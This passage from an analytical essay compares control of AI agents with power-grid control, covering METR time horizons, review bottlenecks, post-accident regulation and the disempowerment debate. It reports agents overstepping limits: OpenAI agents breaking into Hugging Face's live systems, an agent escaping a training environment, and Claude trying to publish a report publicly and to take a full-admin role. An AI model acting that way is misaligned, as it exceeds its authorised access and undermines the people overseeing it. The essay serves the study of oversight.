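### Can bulk approval keep up?

Reviewing work in bulk helps only while the bulk stays small enough to review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how large a job an agent can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form:

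probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k sets how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

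If checking a piece of work takes a twentieth as long as doing it by hand, a 27-hour task needs about 80 minutes of checking. After another tenfold increase in task length, checking would take more than 13 hours, and the reviewer would again be the slowest part of the process. People would then have to check samples, rely on automated tests or review only the goal.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human times are systematically off.

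Agents also do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with OpenAI's records of tasks its staff assigned. The extrapolation overstated the length of task that the same model could complete 80% of the time by a factor of 33. Naam's ratios imply that the real length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible, which would lower any agent's success rate. Even so, people have a practical reason to keep checking an agent that fails one in five 12-minute tasks.

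### Slow layers after accidents

An accident can lead to a binding slow layer of control, as it did on the American grid. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the standards enforceable, and the first ones became mandatory in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

AI companies have started on a similar path. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on the most advanced AI. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that one of his reasons was an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to the same post, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed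 a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is direct evidence for the third step of the argument from speed, although the company was describing its own sacrifice.

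On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a permanent version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

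OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure of how well models predict text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower number. Companies usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and supported the aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Loss measured before this stage doesn't reflect the result, so a company could stay within the limit and keep making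 its models more capable.

Grids have the advantage that anyone can plug in a meter and read the frequency, and no company can improve the reading through training. A limit on AI needs a measure that outsiders can verify and that still tracks what people worry about when companies change how they train their models.

Government access to models before release is a slow layer of control that began without an accident to prompt it. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after release. This testing resembles a grid connection study.

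The third prediction is partly right so far. Accidents led to a pause and a serious proposal, but the lasting change in everyday use was a faster automated check.

### Gradual disempowerment or normal technology?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for pessimism. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them, as companies depend on workers and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen through replacements that are each sensible on their own, without any AI system seizing power. Companies that keep people in charge compete less well against those that don't, and as people lose influence in the economy, they find it harder to defend their influence in politics.

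On this view, keeping the top layer isn't enough. People could go on setting goals and limits, but if they relied on AI for the forecasts, the options and the account of what went wrong, they would be less able to use their right to decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how fast organisations adopt it, and argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people have to change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

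They also think control can take many forms besides approving each action, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. As machines take on more work, more human jobs will consist of specifying tasks and supervising the machines. Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so competition can strengthen control as well as weaken it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that people already use chatbots for serious work, including medicine, without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. The example of Claude Code supports that reply within software, where automatic checking became the default only six months after Anthropic's first study of autonomy. Naam's figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they show how much harder real work is than tests.

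The data on approval can't show which of the two positions is right, because both predict that people will move from approving actions to supervising. The positions differ on whether supervision will still change what happens. Better evidence would be how often a supervisor's objection stops or redirects an agent, whether the organisation could do the work without AI, and whether people keep their 70% share of planning decisions over several years.

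### Where the comparison with grids fails

Grid software has a measurable objective and explicit limits, and a total that is too low shows up in the frequency almost at once.

An agent's instructions leave much more unstated. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public website. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped both. Each action would have served the stated goal but broken a limit that any colleague would have understood. People can't write down every such limit in advance, so setting the goals and limits gives them less control over an agent than over a grid.

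Dispatch software also can't change its own rules, for example by raising the price cap or deciding that customers matter less than cost. But AI agents increasingly help build their successors. According to the PyTorchKR post, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by Anthropic's own measure. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

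Responsibility is also harder to assign. NESO has to explain a blackout in Britain, but if an agent deletes a customer's data, the user who gave the instruction, the company that built the model and the company that designed the automated check may each blame the others.

The most important difference is that AI can read a consultation response and draft a market rule, which the software that took over grid dispatch couldn't do, however long it had. The slow layers of planning and rule-writing stayed with people on the grid, but that doesn't show that slow work is safe from automation.

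Once it does, the argument from speed applies again one layer up. Suppose a regulator needs a week to consider a proposed rule, and companies use agents to submit ten a day. To keep up, the regulator can read summaries, probably written by AI, or approve proposals in groups. Physical and legal delays would remain, but they wouldn't ensure that people still did the work. An agent can fill in the forms for a power line permit even if the permit takes a long time to be approved.

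People are still better at much of this work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But the gap is narrowing. METR rates the newest models' attempts as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

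If that continues, people will keep slow decisions only where a rule reserves them for people. NERC's rules, for example, require a person to issue an Operating Instruction. Such a rule is easier to keep on a grid, because one operator runs each area and can't lose business to a rival that skips the step. AI companies do face that risk, which is why OpenAI wants its limits to apply to every AI company.
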